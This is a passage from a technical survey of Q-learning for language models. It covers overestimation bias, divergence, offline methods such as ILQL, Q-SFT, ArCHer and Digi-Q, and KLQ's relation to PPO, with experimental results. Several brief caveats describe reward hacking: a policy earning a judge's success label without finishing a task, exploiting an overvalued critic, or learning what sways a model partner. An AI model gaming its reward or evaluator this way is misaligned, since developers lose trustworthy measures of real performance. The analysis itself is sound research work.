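Finding the maximum Q-value over tokens takes little computation. If the model's logits are used as Q-values, finding the largest of 128,000 takes 127,999 comparisons, while the forward pass that produces them takes about 14 billion operations in a model with 7 billion parameters.

The objection does hold if each action is a whole response. *QLASS* (2025), a paper on language agents, raises it for this case, arguing that the possible outputs are unbounded and that trying out random text rarely earns any reward. A token-level method avoids searching over whole responses because the Bellman equation breaks that search into one maximum per token. The difficulty is getting correct Q-values, because the model will have tried very few of the 128,000 possible tokens in any given state.

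### Maximisation bias

When a program takes the maximum of several estimated Q-values, the result tends to be too high, even if each estimate is right on average. Suppose that every token in a state has a true value of 0, and that the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest of 10 estimates then averages about 1.5, the largest of 1,000 about 3.2, and the largest of 128,000 about 4.4. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

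The bias grows slowly with the number of actions but in direct proportion to the errors. Halving the errors would reduce the bias as much as cutting the vocabulary from 128,000 tokens to about 50. Developers can shrink the set of actions, for example by blocking tokens that would break a required format. Yang and colleagues also describe methods that replace tokens with a smaller set of learned actions, though researchers have tested these only on models of moderate size.

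A language model computes all its logits from the same internal state, so their errors are partly shared. A shared error shifts every estimate by the same amount, so it doesn't favour any token. If the errors had a correlation of 0.75, the bias would be half as large as with independent errors. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), van Hasselt, Guez and Silver proved that some bias remains even without independence. If all true values in a state are equal and the errors average zero without all being zero, the maximum is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where C is the mean squared error and m is the number of actions. For C = 1 and 128,000 tokens, this lower bound is only about 0.003.

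The errors can arise even when rewards aren't random, which matters for text because a checker usually gives the same answer the same score. Van Hasselt and colleagues took ten actions with identical true values and, for each action, fitted a curve to the exact values at a few sample points. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible curve passed through every sample point but was further off between them. On six Atari games, the deep Q-network's estimates ended up consistently above the returns its best policy earned. In the two most extreme cases, its scores fell once the overestimation began.

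Overestimation does harm when it is uneven, since an equal overestimate for every token would not change their ranking. Bootstrapping passes the uneven errors back to earlier tokens. Without discounting, a bias of 0.001 per token adds up to 1 over a thousand tokens, which equals the full reward for a correct answer in many setups. Sarsa avoids the problem by averaging over the policy's actions instead of taking the maximum. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) tested both kinds of target with zero-mean noise added. Q-learning converged faster, but to values above the optimal ones.

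The standard remedy, *double Q-learning*, keeps two sets of estimates trained on different data. It uses one set to choose the action and the other to estimate its value. In the example with true values of 0, the second set's error is independent of the choice, so the target is right on average. When the true values differ, the target tends to be too low because the first set sometimes chooses a worse action.

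In *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared Q-learning with double Q-learning on a problem with one state, between 20 and 80 actions, and rewards with a standard deviation of 10. After 10,000 updates, Q-learning's highest estimate was above the true maximum of 0, double Q-learning's was below it, and both errors grew with the number of actions. Some of that growth arose because the number of updates was fixed, so each action received on average a quarter as much data with 80 actions as with 20. Their own method uses one set of estimates to shortlist K actions and the other to choose among them. Setting K = 1 gives double Q-learning, and increasing K moves the bias upwards until, at some value, it is roughly zero.

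A second set of estimates takes a lot of memory for a language model. At two bytes per parameter, a frozen copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB. A copy that is also trained needs about 112 GB with the commonly used Adam optimiser, which stores several extra numbers per parameter. A second output layer on the same network needs much less memory, but the two sets of estimates then share many of their errors. Van Hasselt and colleagues avoided the extra network by taking the second set of estimates from the target network. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes this as only a partial correction, and the target network is indeed just an older copy of the main network.

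### Bias in the soft maximum

The KL penalty reduces this bias but does not remove it. The soft maximum, β log Σ π_ref exp(Q/β), is a convex function of the Q-values, so errors that average zero still raise it on average. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens a probability of one half each, and both have a true value of 0. If one estimate is 0.5 too high and the other 0.5 too low, the soft maximum is 0.12 for β = 1, 0.22 for β = 0.5 and 0.43 for β = 0.1, when it should be 0. The ordinary maximum would be 0.5.

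*Extreme Q-Learning* (Garg, Hejna and colleagues, 2023) proves that if each Q-value is right on average, the expected soft maximum is never below the true soft maximum. The expected soft maximum is at most the average Q-value under the reference policy plus β log cosh(Q_max/β), where Q_max is the largest size a Q-value can have. As β shrinks, the second term rises towards Q_max. Not all of this term is error, because the true soft maximum is also above the average. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) reports a similar pattern when the maximum is replaced by an average of the Q-values with softmax weights. This average never overestimates more than the maximum does, but its bias grows as the weights become more concentrated.

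Weighting by π_ref also limits the influence of tokens whose Q-values are too high, provided the reference model assigns them low probability and β is large enough. At β = 0.1, an overestimate of 1.4 gives a one-in-a-million token as much weight as a near-certain one. Yuan and colleagues trained with β = 0.002, where an overestimate of 0.03 is enough.

Fox and colleagues propose starting with a strong penalty and weakening it as the estimates improve. The target is too low when it averages over the prior policy's actions and too high when it takes the maximum, so some penalty strength in between must give the right target, although their proof does not identify that strength. In RLHF, β is part of the objective, so changing it during training also changes which policy is best.

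### Why training can diverge

Q-values can also grow without limit when a method combines function approximation (a network in place of a table), bootstrapping and off-policy data. Suppose token A occurs in the dataset, and token B, which does not occur there, has the highest estimate in the next state. Both have a true value of 0. The network has a single parameter w and treats the two as similar, so its estimate is w for A and 2w for B.

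If w starts at 1 and the step size is 0.1, the first update on A raises w to 1.1, towards the target of 2. This raises the estimate for B, and so the next target, to 2.2. After 50 such updates, w is about 117. If the model were generating its own text, it would try B and get no reward, and that update would lower w by 40%, more than offsetting the 10% increase from A. If a table stored the estimates separately, updating A would not change B, so A's estimate would rise to B's and stop. Without bootstrapping, the target for A would be the actual return, 0.

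A target network slows this loop but does not always break it. In the example, w settles at 2 while the target is frozen at 2, but updating the target network then raises the target to 4. For a language model, the target network would be a third large network in memory, alongside the trained model and the reference model, so Clavier and colleagues reject it. Yuan and colleagues suspect that researchers have largely avoided value-based methods for language models because repeated bootstrapping seemed too unstable at that scale.

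### Certain transitions and double sampling

*Bellman residual minimisation*, an approach from the 1980s, reduces the squared Bellman residual by changing both the estimate and the target, instead of holding the target fixed. In the example, the residual is w − 2w, its square is w², and gradient descent takes w to 0, the correct value.

Random transitions cause a different problem for this method. The booking assistant's question, with its Q-value of 0.8, leads to a state worth 1 if the user replies and 0 if not. Even when all three values are correct, the residual is −0.2 in eight cases out of ten and 0.8 in the other two, so its square averages 0.16. Training can reduce this average by moving the values of the two outcomes closer together, which makes them wrong. An unbiased update needs two independent next states for the same question, but a real conversation provides only one. This is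 known as the *double-sampling problem*.

While the model is writing, each token fully determines the next state, so the extra variance is zero and one sample is enough. Yuan and colleagues' method, TBRM, relies on this and needs neither a target network nor a critic. With one answer per prompt, its peak GPU memory was a third lower than PPO's. The extra variance returns whenever a user replies or a tool gives an unpredictable result. A simulated user could provide a second sample by answering the same question twice, but this would require generating more text.

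A small residual means only that the estimates agree with one another on the data. If an early estimate is wrong and a later one is right, training may change the later one to match the wrong one.

### Tokens missing from the data

In offline learning, almost every state has untested tokens like B. A long partial answer usually occurs only once in a dataset, so the data contain only one of its 128,000 possible next tokens, and the network has to extrapolate the values of the rest. Taking the maximum then tends to select the token whose value the network overestimates most. Fox and colleagues point out that a model that generates its own text tends to correct such errors, because an estimate that is too high leads it to try the token and observe the result. A model trained on a fixed dataset can't test its estimates this way.

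The standard remedy is a conservative penalty. For a token a in the data, conservative Q-learning adds a multiple of

log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

to the loss, which lowers the estimates of highly rated tokens and raises that of the recorded one. In a language model, this is the usual next-token prediction loss with Q-values as the logits, so it costs almost nothing to compute. ILQL, a method for learning from recorded dialogues, includes a penalty of this kind. The drawback is that a heavy penalty turns training into imitation of the dataset, and it marks down good tokens that the writers rarely used along with the bad ones.

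Garg and colleagues avoid unseen actions altogether. Given the Q-values x of recorded actions, they choose V to minimise the average of

exp((x − V)/β) − (x − V)/β − 1

The loss is lowest at β log E[exp(x/β)], the soft maximum over recorded actions. If a state has only one recorded token, the soft maximum is just that token's value, so any improvement has to come from the network treating similar states alike. The exponential is also hard to handle when β is small, because a Q-value only 1 above V adds about 22,000 to the loss at β = 0.1.

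### Rewards at the end of long answers

Even when the estimates at the end of an answer are accurate, one-step targets pass the reward back to earlier tokens slowly, as in the thank-you notes example. If a program that stores its estimates in a table replays the same 1,000-token answer in reading order with α = 0.5, the first token's estimate is still practically zero after 1,800 passes and reaches half the reward after about 2,000. A target network makes this slower, because credit moves back only one token per refresh. At one refresh every 10,000 updates, the interval Roitman gives as an example, reaching the first token would take about 10 million updates. A neural network can generalise between positions, but Clavier and colleagues expect it to behave similarly.

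*Multi-step targets* add up the rewards over the next K tokens before using an estimate:

rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + … + γᴷ⁻¹ rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᴷ V(sₜ₊ₖ)

With K = 100, credit crosses a thousand tokens in ten steps. *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) also derives that the error from V is proportional to γᴷ. When γ = 1, as is usual for language models, that factor is 1, and the benefit comes from having fewer estimates in the chain.

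Longer targets cause problems in off-policy learning. If an old transcript begins well and ends badly, the bad ending counts against the good beginning, as it did for "Many" under the policy gradient. The usual correction multiplies together each token's ratio of new to old probability. If each ratio is 1.05, the product over 100 tokens is about 131, so a few answers can dominate an update.

The KL penalty can avoid the need for these ratios. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, the two possible last tokens had rewards of 0 and 1, and their state had a value of 0.41. Under the best policy, subtracting β log(π/π_ref) from the reward gives 0 + 0.41 = 0.41 for the first token and 1 − 0.59 = 0.41 for the second. Either token therefore gives the correct value, no matter which policy generated it. The same holds when these terms are summed over a longer passage. ShiQ, the method of Clavier and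 colleagues, applies this condition from every token to the end of the answer, and TBRM applies it once per answer. The KL penalty already requires the reference model's probabilities, so these methods need little extra memory. However, errors in the log ratios also add up over the answer.

Yuan and colleagues prove that TBRM can learn from text written by any policy that covers the relevant states, provided the network can represent the optimal Q-values. The amount of data needed depends on how much the two policies differ in the states they visit, summed over positions, and not explicitly on a product of token ratios. This is less of an improvement for text than it appears, because each state contains all the earlier tokens, so the difference at the last position already includes the ratio for every token in the answer. Old text from a very different model may therefore still be of little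 use for long answers.

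## Experiments on recorded dialogues and games

Multi-turn dialogue was a natural first case for Q-learning on language models. Policy gradients need fresh text, which is easy to generate for a mathematics problem because a developer can restart the model from the same prompt and sample dozens of answers. Yang and colleagues give this as one reason why methods without a critic became the default. A developer cannot restart a conversation with a customer in this way, but many companies have large archives of old conversations that off-policy methods can learn from.

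### What old conversations can teach

The simplest way to learn from an archive of mixed quality is *filtered fine-tuning*, which trains the model to imitate only the conversations with the highest rewards. This works if the archive contains conversations that are good from beginning to end. But a strict filter would discard a conversation that opens well and ends badly, while Q-learning can combine its opening with a better ending from another conversation. Reinforcement learning researchers call this *stitching*. In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) give it as their main argument for using Q-learning on recorded dialogue.

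A second alternative, *single-step reinforcement learning*, learns values, but only for the average behaviour in the data. The model then favours the tokens with the highest values. Snell and colleagues show the drawback with an example about film reviews. Most positive reviews begin "The movie was" and most negative ones begin "The movie wasn't", but the most positive of all also begin "The movie wasn't". Suppose every review that begins with "was" earns 0.5, while one in ten of those that begin with "wasn't" earns 1 and the rest earn 0. The single-step value of "wasn't" is then 0.1, so the model chooses "was". Q-learning gives "wasn't" a value of 1, because a model that starts that way can still write the best ending.

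### Implicit language Q-learning

Snell and colleagues' method, implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), has to find the best continuation without trusting estimates for tokens that the data do not contain. It never takes a maximum over the vocabulary. Instead it fits V(s) to the Q-values of recorded tokens by minimising the average of

| τ − 1[u < 0] | · u², with u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where 1[u < 0] equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, positive and negative errors count equally, and V is the ordinary average. At τ = 0.9, a token whose Q-value lies above V counts nine times as much as one that lies equally far below it, which pulls V upwards. The result is called an *expectile*, and it approaches the highest recorded value as τ approaches 1. For the reviews that begin with "wasn't", it gives:

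| τ | Value of "The movie wasn't" |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 |

Snell and colleagues used values of τ between 0.6 and 0.9, so ILQL lies between Sarsa and Q-learning. At τ = 0.9, the value of "wasn't" in this example only equals that of "was".

The Q-values come from ordinary regression towards r + γV(s′), which averages over chance in the other speaker's replies. The expectile applies only to the model's own choice of tokens. The booking assistant's question therefore keeps its value of 0.8, with no extra credit for the users who happened to reply.

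ILQL also adds the conservative penalty on unseen tokens, with a weight between 0.0001 and 1 depending on the task. To generate text, it uses a second model, trained to imitate the whole dataset, and shifts that model's probabilities:

π(a | s) ∝ π_D(a | s) exp( m (Q(s, a) − V(s)) )

Here π_D is the imitation model and m sets how much weight the values get. This has the same form as the ideal policy under a KL penalty, with π_D as the reference model and m as 1/β. A developer can change m after training, whereas changing β in PPO requires retraining. ILQL needs extra computation because it uses three networks in training and two in use. Training took about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

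### ILQL's results

All the experiments used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with roughly 100 million parameters. The first task was Wordle, in which a player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word, and coloured squares show after each guess which letters are right. The data came from 214,930 games posted on Twitter. The posts showed only the squares, so Snell and colleagues filled in words that matched the colours.

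In the second task, Visual Dialogue, the model generates questions about a picture it cannot see, and another model generates the answers. The first model loses 1 point each turn until a third model can identify the picture well enough from the conversation. Snell and colleagues tested this original reward and two modified versions. One subtracts 2 points whenever the answer is a plain "yes" or "no", and the stricter one does so for any of a longer list of uninformative replies.

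| Method | Wordle | Visual Dialogue, original reward | With yes/no penalty | With stricter penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on all data | −2.61 | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −2.38 | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Single-step RL | −2.23 | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| ILQL | −2.13 | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

On the original reward, the differences are about the size of the statistical uncertainty. Snell and colleagues explain that the recorded questions were already nearly optimal for that reward, so they changed the reward to create a case where imitation would fail. This fairly tests whether the method can depart from its data, but it doesn't show how often real datasets are this poorly matched to a developer's goal.

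The single-step baseline is ILQL with τ = 0.5, so comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of aiming above the average. The baseline achieved most of ILQL's gain over plain fine-tuning, with 79% of it on Wordle, 94% with the yes/no penalty and 88% with the stricter one. Snell and colleagues reported the best of twelve combinations of τ and m for ILQL but the best of only three settings for the single-step method, which gave ILQL more chances to do well. Given this selection, ILQL's lead of 0.34 with the yes/no penalty is too small to be convincing, since each score has an uncertainty of 0.13 or 0.14. Its lead of 1.06 with the stricter penalty is more convincing.

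Two other forms of Q-learning did worse than ILQL on the yes/no reward. One, which took the true maximum over the vocabulary with the same kind of conservative penalty, scored −7.32, below even the single-step method. This would be expected if the maximum selects tokens whose values are overestimated. The other, an earlier form of soft Q-learning, scored −10.05 and often produced incomprehensible text, although Snell and colleagues say more tuning might have helped. CHAI, which assigns values to whole messages and chooses among several sampled ones, matched ILQL's −5.57, but it took 12 seconds per dialogue instead of 5, and its score depended more on its settings.

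The third task, replying to Reddit comments, had only one turn but a noisy reward. An automatic filter gave 0 to harmless replies, −5 to moderately toxic ones and −10 to toxic ones. Plain fine-tuning averaged −3.51 and filtered fine-tuning −0.74, while ILQL and the single-step method both scored 0, the maximum. Filtered fine-tuning imitates any borderline comment that the filter happened to pass, whereas a learned value averages over similar comments. When Snell and colleagues randomly relabelled the moderately toxic comments as harmless or toxic, filtered fine-tuning fell to −1.61 and the other two stayed at 0. These results favour learned values over filtering, but they are little evidence for Q-learning in particular, since the single-step method did as well as ILQL.

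The comments with perfect scores were less varied. In a small study, 41 raters found none of 164 ILQL comments toxic at m = 32 and 4 of 164 at m = 4, compared with 43 of 159 from plain fine-tuning. But they judged the comments at m = 4 more diverse than those at m = 32 in 282 of 289 comparisons. At m = 32, the comments shared almost no words with real replies to the same posts. A model that wrote the same harmless phrase every time would earn the same reward as one that conversed well without toxicity.

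### Q-SFT: token probabilities as values

Evaluations published in 2023, after ILQL, found that supervised training often beat Q-learning on language tasks, according to *Q-SFT* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024). Hong, Dragan and Levine suspected that the cause was the new output layers, which ILQL uses to predict Q-values and which start from random weights. ILQL therefore keeps the pretrained model's internal features but discards its token probabilities, which already contain much of what the model knows.

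Q-SFT makes those probabilities stand for values, using a weighted version of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It requires rewards scaled so that no conversation can earn more than 1 in total. For each recorded token a, it computes a target

w = r + γ max p(a′ | s′) / π_D(a′ | s′)

where p is the network in training (a slowly updated copy, as with a target network) and π_D is again a model that imitates the data. The loss is

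−w log p(a | s) − (1 − w)/(n − 1) · Σ log p(a′ | s)

with the sum over the other n − 1 tokens in the vocabulary. If w is 1, this is normal fine-tuning on the recorded token. If w is 0, the loss pushes probability away from that token and spreads it over all the others.

The thank-you notes show why this yields values. Three-quarters of the notes continue "Many" with "thanks", worth 1, and a quarter with "regrets", worth 0. After training, "thanks" has a probability of about 0.75, "regrets" has almost none, and the remaining 0.25 is spread thinly over the rest of the vocabulary. In general, p is close to π_D × Q, so dividing p by π_D recovers the Q-value, which for "thanks" is 0.75/0.75 = 1. As in Q-learning, this value becomes the target for "Many", although the notes averaged only 0.75.

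Hong and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, p lies between π_D × Q and Q for every token whose Q-value is not negligible. They correctly describe p as a conservative estimate, but the range can be very wide. For example, if one token has a Q-value of 1 and makes up 1% of the data, while another has a Q-value of 0.5 and makes up 90%, their probabilities after training are about 0.01 and 0.45, so the worse token gets a much higher probability. Q-SFT then generates text from π_D(a | s) exp(m p(a | s)), without dividing by π_D again, so raising m favours the common token even more. With true Q-values, the rare token would overtake it once m exceeded 9.

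Dividing by the imitation model's probability in the target carries the opposite risk. With a vocabulary of 50,000, spreading 0.25 over the other tokens gives each about five in a million. If the imitation model gives one of those tokens a probability of one in a hundred million, the ratio for that token is 500, although no true value can exceed 1. The maximum would then select that token unless the implementation caps the ratio or ignores rare tokens.

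Hong and colleagues tested the method on chess, Wordle and Twenty Questions with GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters. They also tested it on household tasks in a simulator called ALFWorld with LLaVA-1.6, which accepts images as well as text. The ALFWorld figures below are averages over its six types of task.

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | ILQL | Q-SFT | Larger model, prompted only | Average in the data |
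|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Wordle | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 | −4.96 | −4.12 |
| Twenty Questions | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 | −13.2 | −17.3 |
| ALFWorld | 13.7% | 9.5% | 22.0% | 20.7% | 34% |

On Wordle and Twenty Questions, both value-based methods clearly improved on the players in the data, as offline learning is meant to do. On chess and ALFWorld, Q-SFT did best among the trained models, but all of them did worse than their own training data. The chess data came from Stockfish, a strong chess program set to various levels, and the network started from random weights, so some of the gap may be because the network struggled to learn the game at all. The tables don't include filtered fine-tuning, the simple baseline that had been competitive in earlier work.

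In WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model must find and buy a product that fits a description, Q-SFT scored 0.63 out of 1, against 0.55 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.60 for GPT-3.5 with prompting. Two robot tasks tested the learning rule without language pretraining. Q-SFT succeeded in 94% of attempts at picking up an object and 64% at placing one, while Q-transformer, a method designed for robots, reached 92% and 68%. With 100 attempts each, these differences are too small to show that either method is better. The success rates for plain imitation were 44% and 32%.

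Q-SFT is meant to preserve more of what a model learned in pretraining. The most direct test of this idea used larger versions of GPT-2 and a tenth of the Twenty Questions data. Q-SFT's advantage over ILQL grew with model size, as expected if this idea is correct. The largest version was about five times the size of GPT-2 medium, so the trend covers a narrow range by current standards.

### Values for whole messages

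Passing credit back through every token of a long conversation is slow. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024) found in one *ArCHer* experiment that ILQL took more than ten days to converge, while filtered fine-tuning took less than a day. They also could not get a token-level deep Q-network to score above zero.

ArCHer trains a critic on data from a replay buffer to estimate the Q-value of each complete message, so reward information passes from the end of a twenty-turn conversation to its start in twenty steps. A policy gradient then trains the language model, treating each message as a short episode whose final reward is the critic's advantage estimate. The critic's targets average over messages that the current model would write, instead of taking a maximum. ArCHer therefore learns from off-policy data, but its Q-values are those of the current policy, as in Sarsa.

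Zhou and colleagues report that ArCHer was about 100 times as sample-efficient as PPO. The figure comes from Twenty Questions, where PPO needed more than 100,000 games to reach an average score just above −17 and ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. That score is poor, since the worst possible is −20 and plain imitation reached −16.8 in the paper's offline test. Reusing old games does help, but the factor of 100 applies to early learning, not to the number of games needed to play well.

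The offline score also depended on how the policy used its Q-values. ArCHer scored −14.1 when the language model imitated recorded messages, weighted by their advantage, and the critic used ILQL's expectile. With Sarsa targets instead of the expectile, it scored −14.5, and filtered fine-tuning scored −15.4. When a policy gradient maximized the critic's estimates without constraint, the score fell to −20. The model had probably found messages that the critic overvalued, and there were no new games to correct the critic.

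### A Q-function for controlling phones

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Digi-Q*, applied Q-learning to real apps and websites on an emulated Android phone. The state is a screenshot with the history so far, and an action is a command such as a tap at certain coordinates. Training a large model end to end by bootstrapping had proved unstable, so they first trained an image-reading model to predict whether an action would visibly change the screen. They then froze that model and trained a small network on top, with about 1% of the parameters, to estimate Q-values from about 1,000 to 1,300 recorded attempts per task set. For each recorded screen, the policy proposed 16 actions and learned to imitate the one with the highest Q-value if it was better than average.

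| Method | General tasks | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning, offline | 54.5% | 43.8% |
| DigiRL, offline | 59.0% | 47.6% |
| Digi-Q, offline | 71.2% | 58.0% |
| DigiRL with live practice | 74.5% | 57.3% |

DigiRL, the strongest earlier method, estimates the value of states but not of individual actions. Bai and colleagues report that Digi-Q improved on DigiRL's offline version by 21.2%, a relative gain equal to about 11 percentage points. More importantly, Digi-Q matched or came close to the results of live practice without using the phone during training.

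They also compared bootstrapping with its main alternative, learning from the final outcomes of recorded attempts, known as *Monte Carlo* returns. With the same network, this alternative lowered success on web shopping from 58.0% to 37.5%. This drop is much larger than the gap between ILQL and its single-step version, but the comparisons differ because both of Snell and colleagues' methods bootstrap, and Digi-Q's targets average over the policy's actions. Success also fell to 31.9% without the preliminary training on screen changes, and to 19.4% when advantage-weighted imitation replaced the choice among 16 actions. The latter is below the 25.0% achieved by the policy that had collected the data.

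Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, labelled each attempt a success or a failure, both for the training rewards and for the test. A policy that had learned to get a success label without finishing the task would therefore have scored well. The filtered and DigiRL baselines were scored the same way, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the absolute percentages.

### Advising a larger model

Developers who use a model through a paid interface cannot change its weights. In *Planning without Search*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025) instead trained a small critic to guide GPT-4. Before each message, GPT-4 writes its intended strategy and describes two good and two bad outcomes that might follow. The critic estimates how likely the strategy is to lead to each outcome, and GPT-4 can then revise its plan. The critic learns these probabilities from recorded conversations, using ILQL's expectile loss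 but with a reward of 1 for reaching a particular outcome.

On WebShop, the share of fully successful purchases rose from 27% with prompting alone to 48% with the critic. In Avalon, a game of hidden roles, the win rate rose from 21% to 47%, and in a charity appeal the average donation rose from $0.54 to $0.87. The best search methods, which simulate many possible futures before acting, reached 48% on WebShop and 42% in Avalon. With 100 test runs per task, the five-point difference in Avalon could easily be chance. The critic was much faster, however, taking 5 or 6 seconds per decision where those searches took 46 and 62.

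When the critic gave GPT-4 a plain Q-value, a single number for the chance of success, the results were 27%, 25% and $0.53, about the same as without a critic. However, GPT-4 had to revise its plan in response to that number instead of picking the highest-rated of several plans, so the problem may be how GPT-4 used the value and not the value itself. The reinforcement learning baselines ran on GPT-2, a mismatch that Hong and colleagues acknowledge, so beating them shows little about the learning method.

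In the persuasion task, GPT-3.5 played the donor, with instructions to be sceptical. Nearly all the conversational tests use a model as the partner. A language model answers the questions in Twenty Questions, and a model trained for the purpose answers them in Visual Dialogue. A policy can therefore score well on persuasion or questioning by learning what influences the model, which may not influence a person. This is a particular concern for offline learning, which is attractive because it can use archives of real conversations. Programs also produced most of the data in these studies, apart from the Wordle games, the Reddit comments and the human-written part of Visual Dialogue.

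### Bootstrapping against Monte Carlo on larger models

Verma, Tec and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning*, provide a comparison by researchers who had no stake in ILQL. They wanted to test a way of weighting training conversations, and used ILQL and Monte Carlo regression as two interchangeable learning methods. The test tasks came from categories absent from the training data, such as new kinds of product. These are the scores without any weighting, where higher is better:

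| Task and model | Amount of data | Monte Carlo | ILQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen 3.5-9B | Low | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| WebShop, Llama-3-8B | Low | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| WebShop, Llama-3-8B | High | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Car negotiation, GPT-2 | Low | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Car negotiation, GPT-2 | High | 32.3 | 35.3 |
| Twenty Questions, GPT-2 | Low | 1.01 | 0.38 |
| Twenty Questions, GPT-2 | High | 2.22 | 2.60 |

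ILQL does better than Monte Carlo in five of the seven rows, but only four of the differences exceed twice their standard error. Two of those four favour ILQL (WebShop with Llama and little data, and car negotiation with more data), and two favour Monte Carlo (WebShop with more data, and Twenty Questions with little). Neither model size nor the amount of data explains which method did better.

The choice of conversations often mattered more than the choice of method. With the full set of Twenty Questions games, Verma and colleagues' weighting of the recorded games raised ILQL's score from 2.60 to 5.38 and the Monte Carlo score from 2.22 to 3.83. The weighted versions had an advantage, since they used a small validation set from the same categories as the test and the unweighted versions did not. ILQL, which bootstraps, gained more than Monte Carlo with the full set but less with the small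 set of games, where its score rose from 0.38 to 0.51 and the Monte Carlo score rose from 1.01 to 2.90.

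## Experiments on human preferences: Q-learning against PPO and DPO

Most of the baselines in the dialogue experiments were forms of imitation rather than the methods developers usually use for RLHF. Preference data allow a more direct comparison because researchers can keep the reward model and the KL penalty fixed and change only the learning rule. Any difference in score then has to come from the rule, its settings or chance.

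An early study, *Inverse-Q* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2024), extended DPO so that a model learns token by token from its own responses, without a separate reward model or critic. It reported that this method matched and possibly beat PPO on speed of convergence and agreement with human preferences. But PPO learns from a reward model and this method does not, so the comparison changes the reward as well as the learning rule.

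### The KLQ update

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) makes the cleaner comparison, because its method, KLQ, follows the same training cycle as PPO and changes only the loss.

A Q-network with random weights could not write sensible text, so KLQ builds its Q-values from the language model, with the same decomposition that Schulman and colleagues used:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + β log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) )

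V is an added output that starts with random weights, and π starts as the reference model.

For each token, KLQ computes a Bellman residual δ, then adds the residuals of later tokens with shrinking weights to form a target G:

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)

Gₜ = Q(sₜ, aₜ) + α( δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + … )

Training minimises (Q − G)² with G held fixed. KLQ has no separate objective for the policy. Because Q contains log π, an update that raises a token's Q-value raises V or the token's probability, or both.

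With α = 1, setting λ to 0 gives the one-step target of ordinary Q-learning, and setting it to 1 gives the return that actually followed. Brown and colleagues used 0.95 to avoid the slow spread of credit under one-step targets. This choice brings KLQ close to a policy gradient. For example, if V is 0.75 both before and after "Many" in the fourth thank-you note, "Many regrets", and the policy still equals the reference model, the residual is 0 at "Many" and −0.75 at "regrets". The target for "Many" is then 0.75 with λ = 0 but about 0.04 with λ = 0.95, because almost all of the drop at "regrets" is carried back to it.

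KLQ also gives up reusing old text. It makes four passes over each batch of 192 answers and then discards it. Brown and colleagues justify this by saying that generating text is not usually the bottleneck in training language models, although they see off-policy learning as a promising extension. Clavier and colleagues take the opposite view and give the computation needed to generate text as a main reason to want Q-learning.

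### In what sense KLQ is equivalent to PPO

The equivalence that Schulman and colleagues proved covers a single gradient step on fresh text. Brown and colleagues prove a result for the other extreme, in which each round minimises the loss completely. The Q-values after each round then correspond exactly to a policy and a value function that a modified PPO would produce. That PPO fits V by regression and chooses the policy that maximises

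E[ (π / π_old) A ] − κ KL(π ‖ π_old) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with κ = β(1 − α)/α

where π_old is the policy that wrote the batch and A is the estimated advantage.

This objective resembles PPO-penalty, a variant of PPO that discourages large steps with a KL penalty instead of clipping. The two differ in the direction of the KL divergence between the old and new policies, and this objective's target for V uses the new policy's KL term, whereas PPO's uses the old policy's. The experiments compared KLQ with the common clipped version of PPO, which the theorem does not cover.

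The step size α determines how strongly the equivalent PPO holds the policy near its predecessor. At α = 0.5, κ equals β. At α = 1, the value used in all the experiments, κ is zero, so only the pull of the reference model limits the equivalent PPO's steps. In practice, KLQ's steps stayed small because training stopped after four passes over the data, well short of the complete minimisation that the proof assumes. The proof also requires data that cover every state and action, and Q-values that can change in one state without affecting others. The result therefore explains why the two methods might behave alike, but does not guarantee it.

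### KLQ's rewards and the judge's verdicts

Brown and colleagues compared KLQ with PPO on summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and on writing the final reply in conversations with an assistant (Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" dataset, HH). The policies were fine-tuned versions of Pythia-1B. Each run used 75,000 answers and took about five hours on four GPUs, with training times differing by no more than two minutes between the methods. Both methods used default settings that earlier work had tuned for PPO, which if anything put KLQ at a disadvantage.

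The methods reached about the same final value of the training objective (the reward minus the KL penalty) on both tasks, though KLQ was sometimes slightly behind on dialogue. Varying β produced similar trade-offs between reward and distance from the reference model, and the differences looked like noise. KLQ achieved this without special rescaling, even though its loss at the default β of 0.05 weights the error in V 20 times as heavily as the policy gradient. Schulman and colleagues had found training on Atari unstable at a weight of 100.

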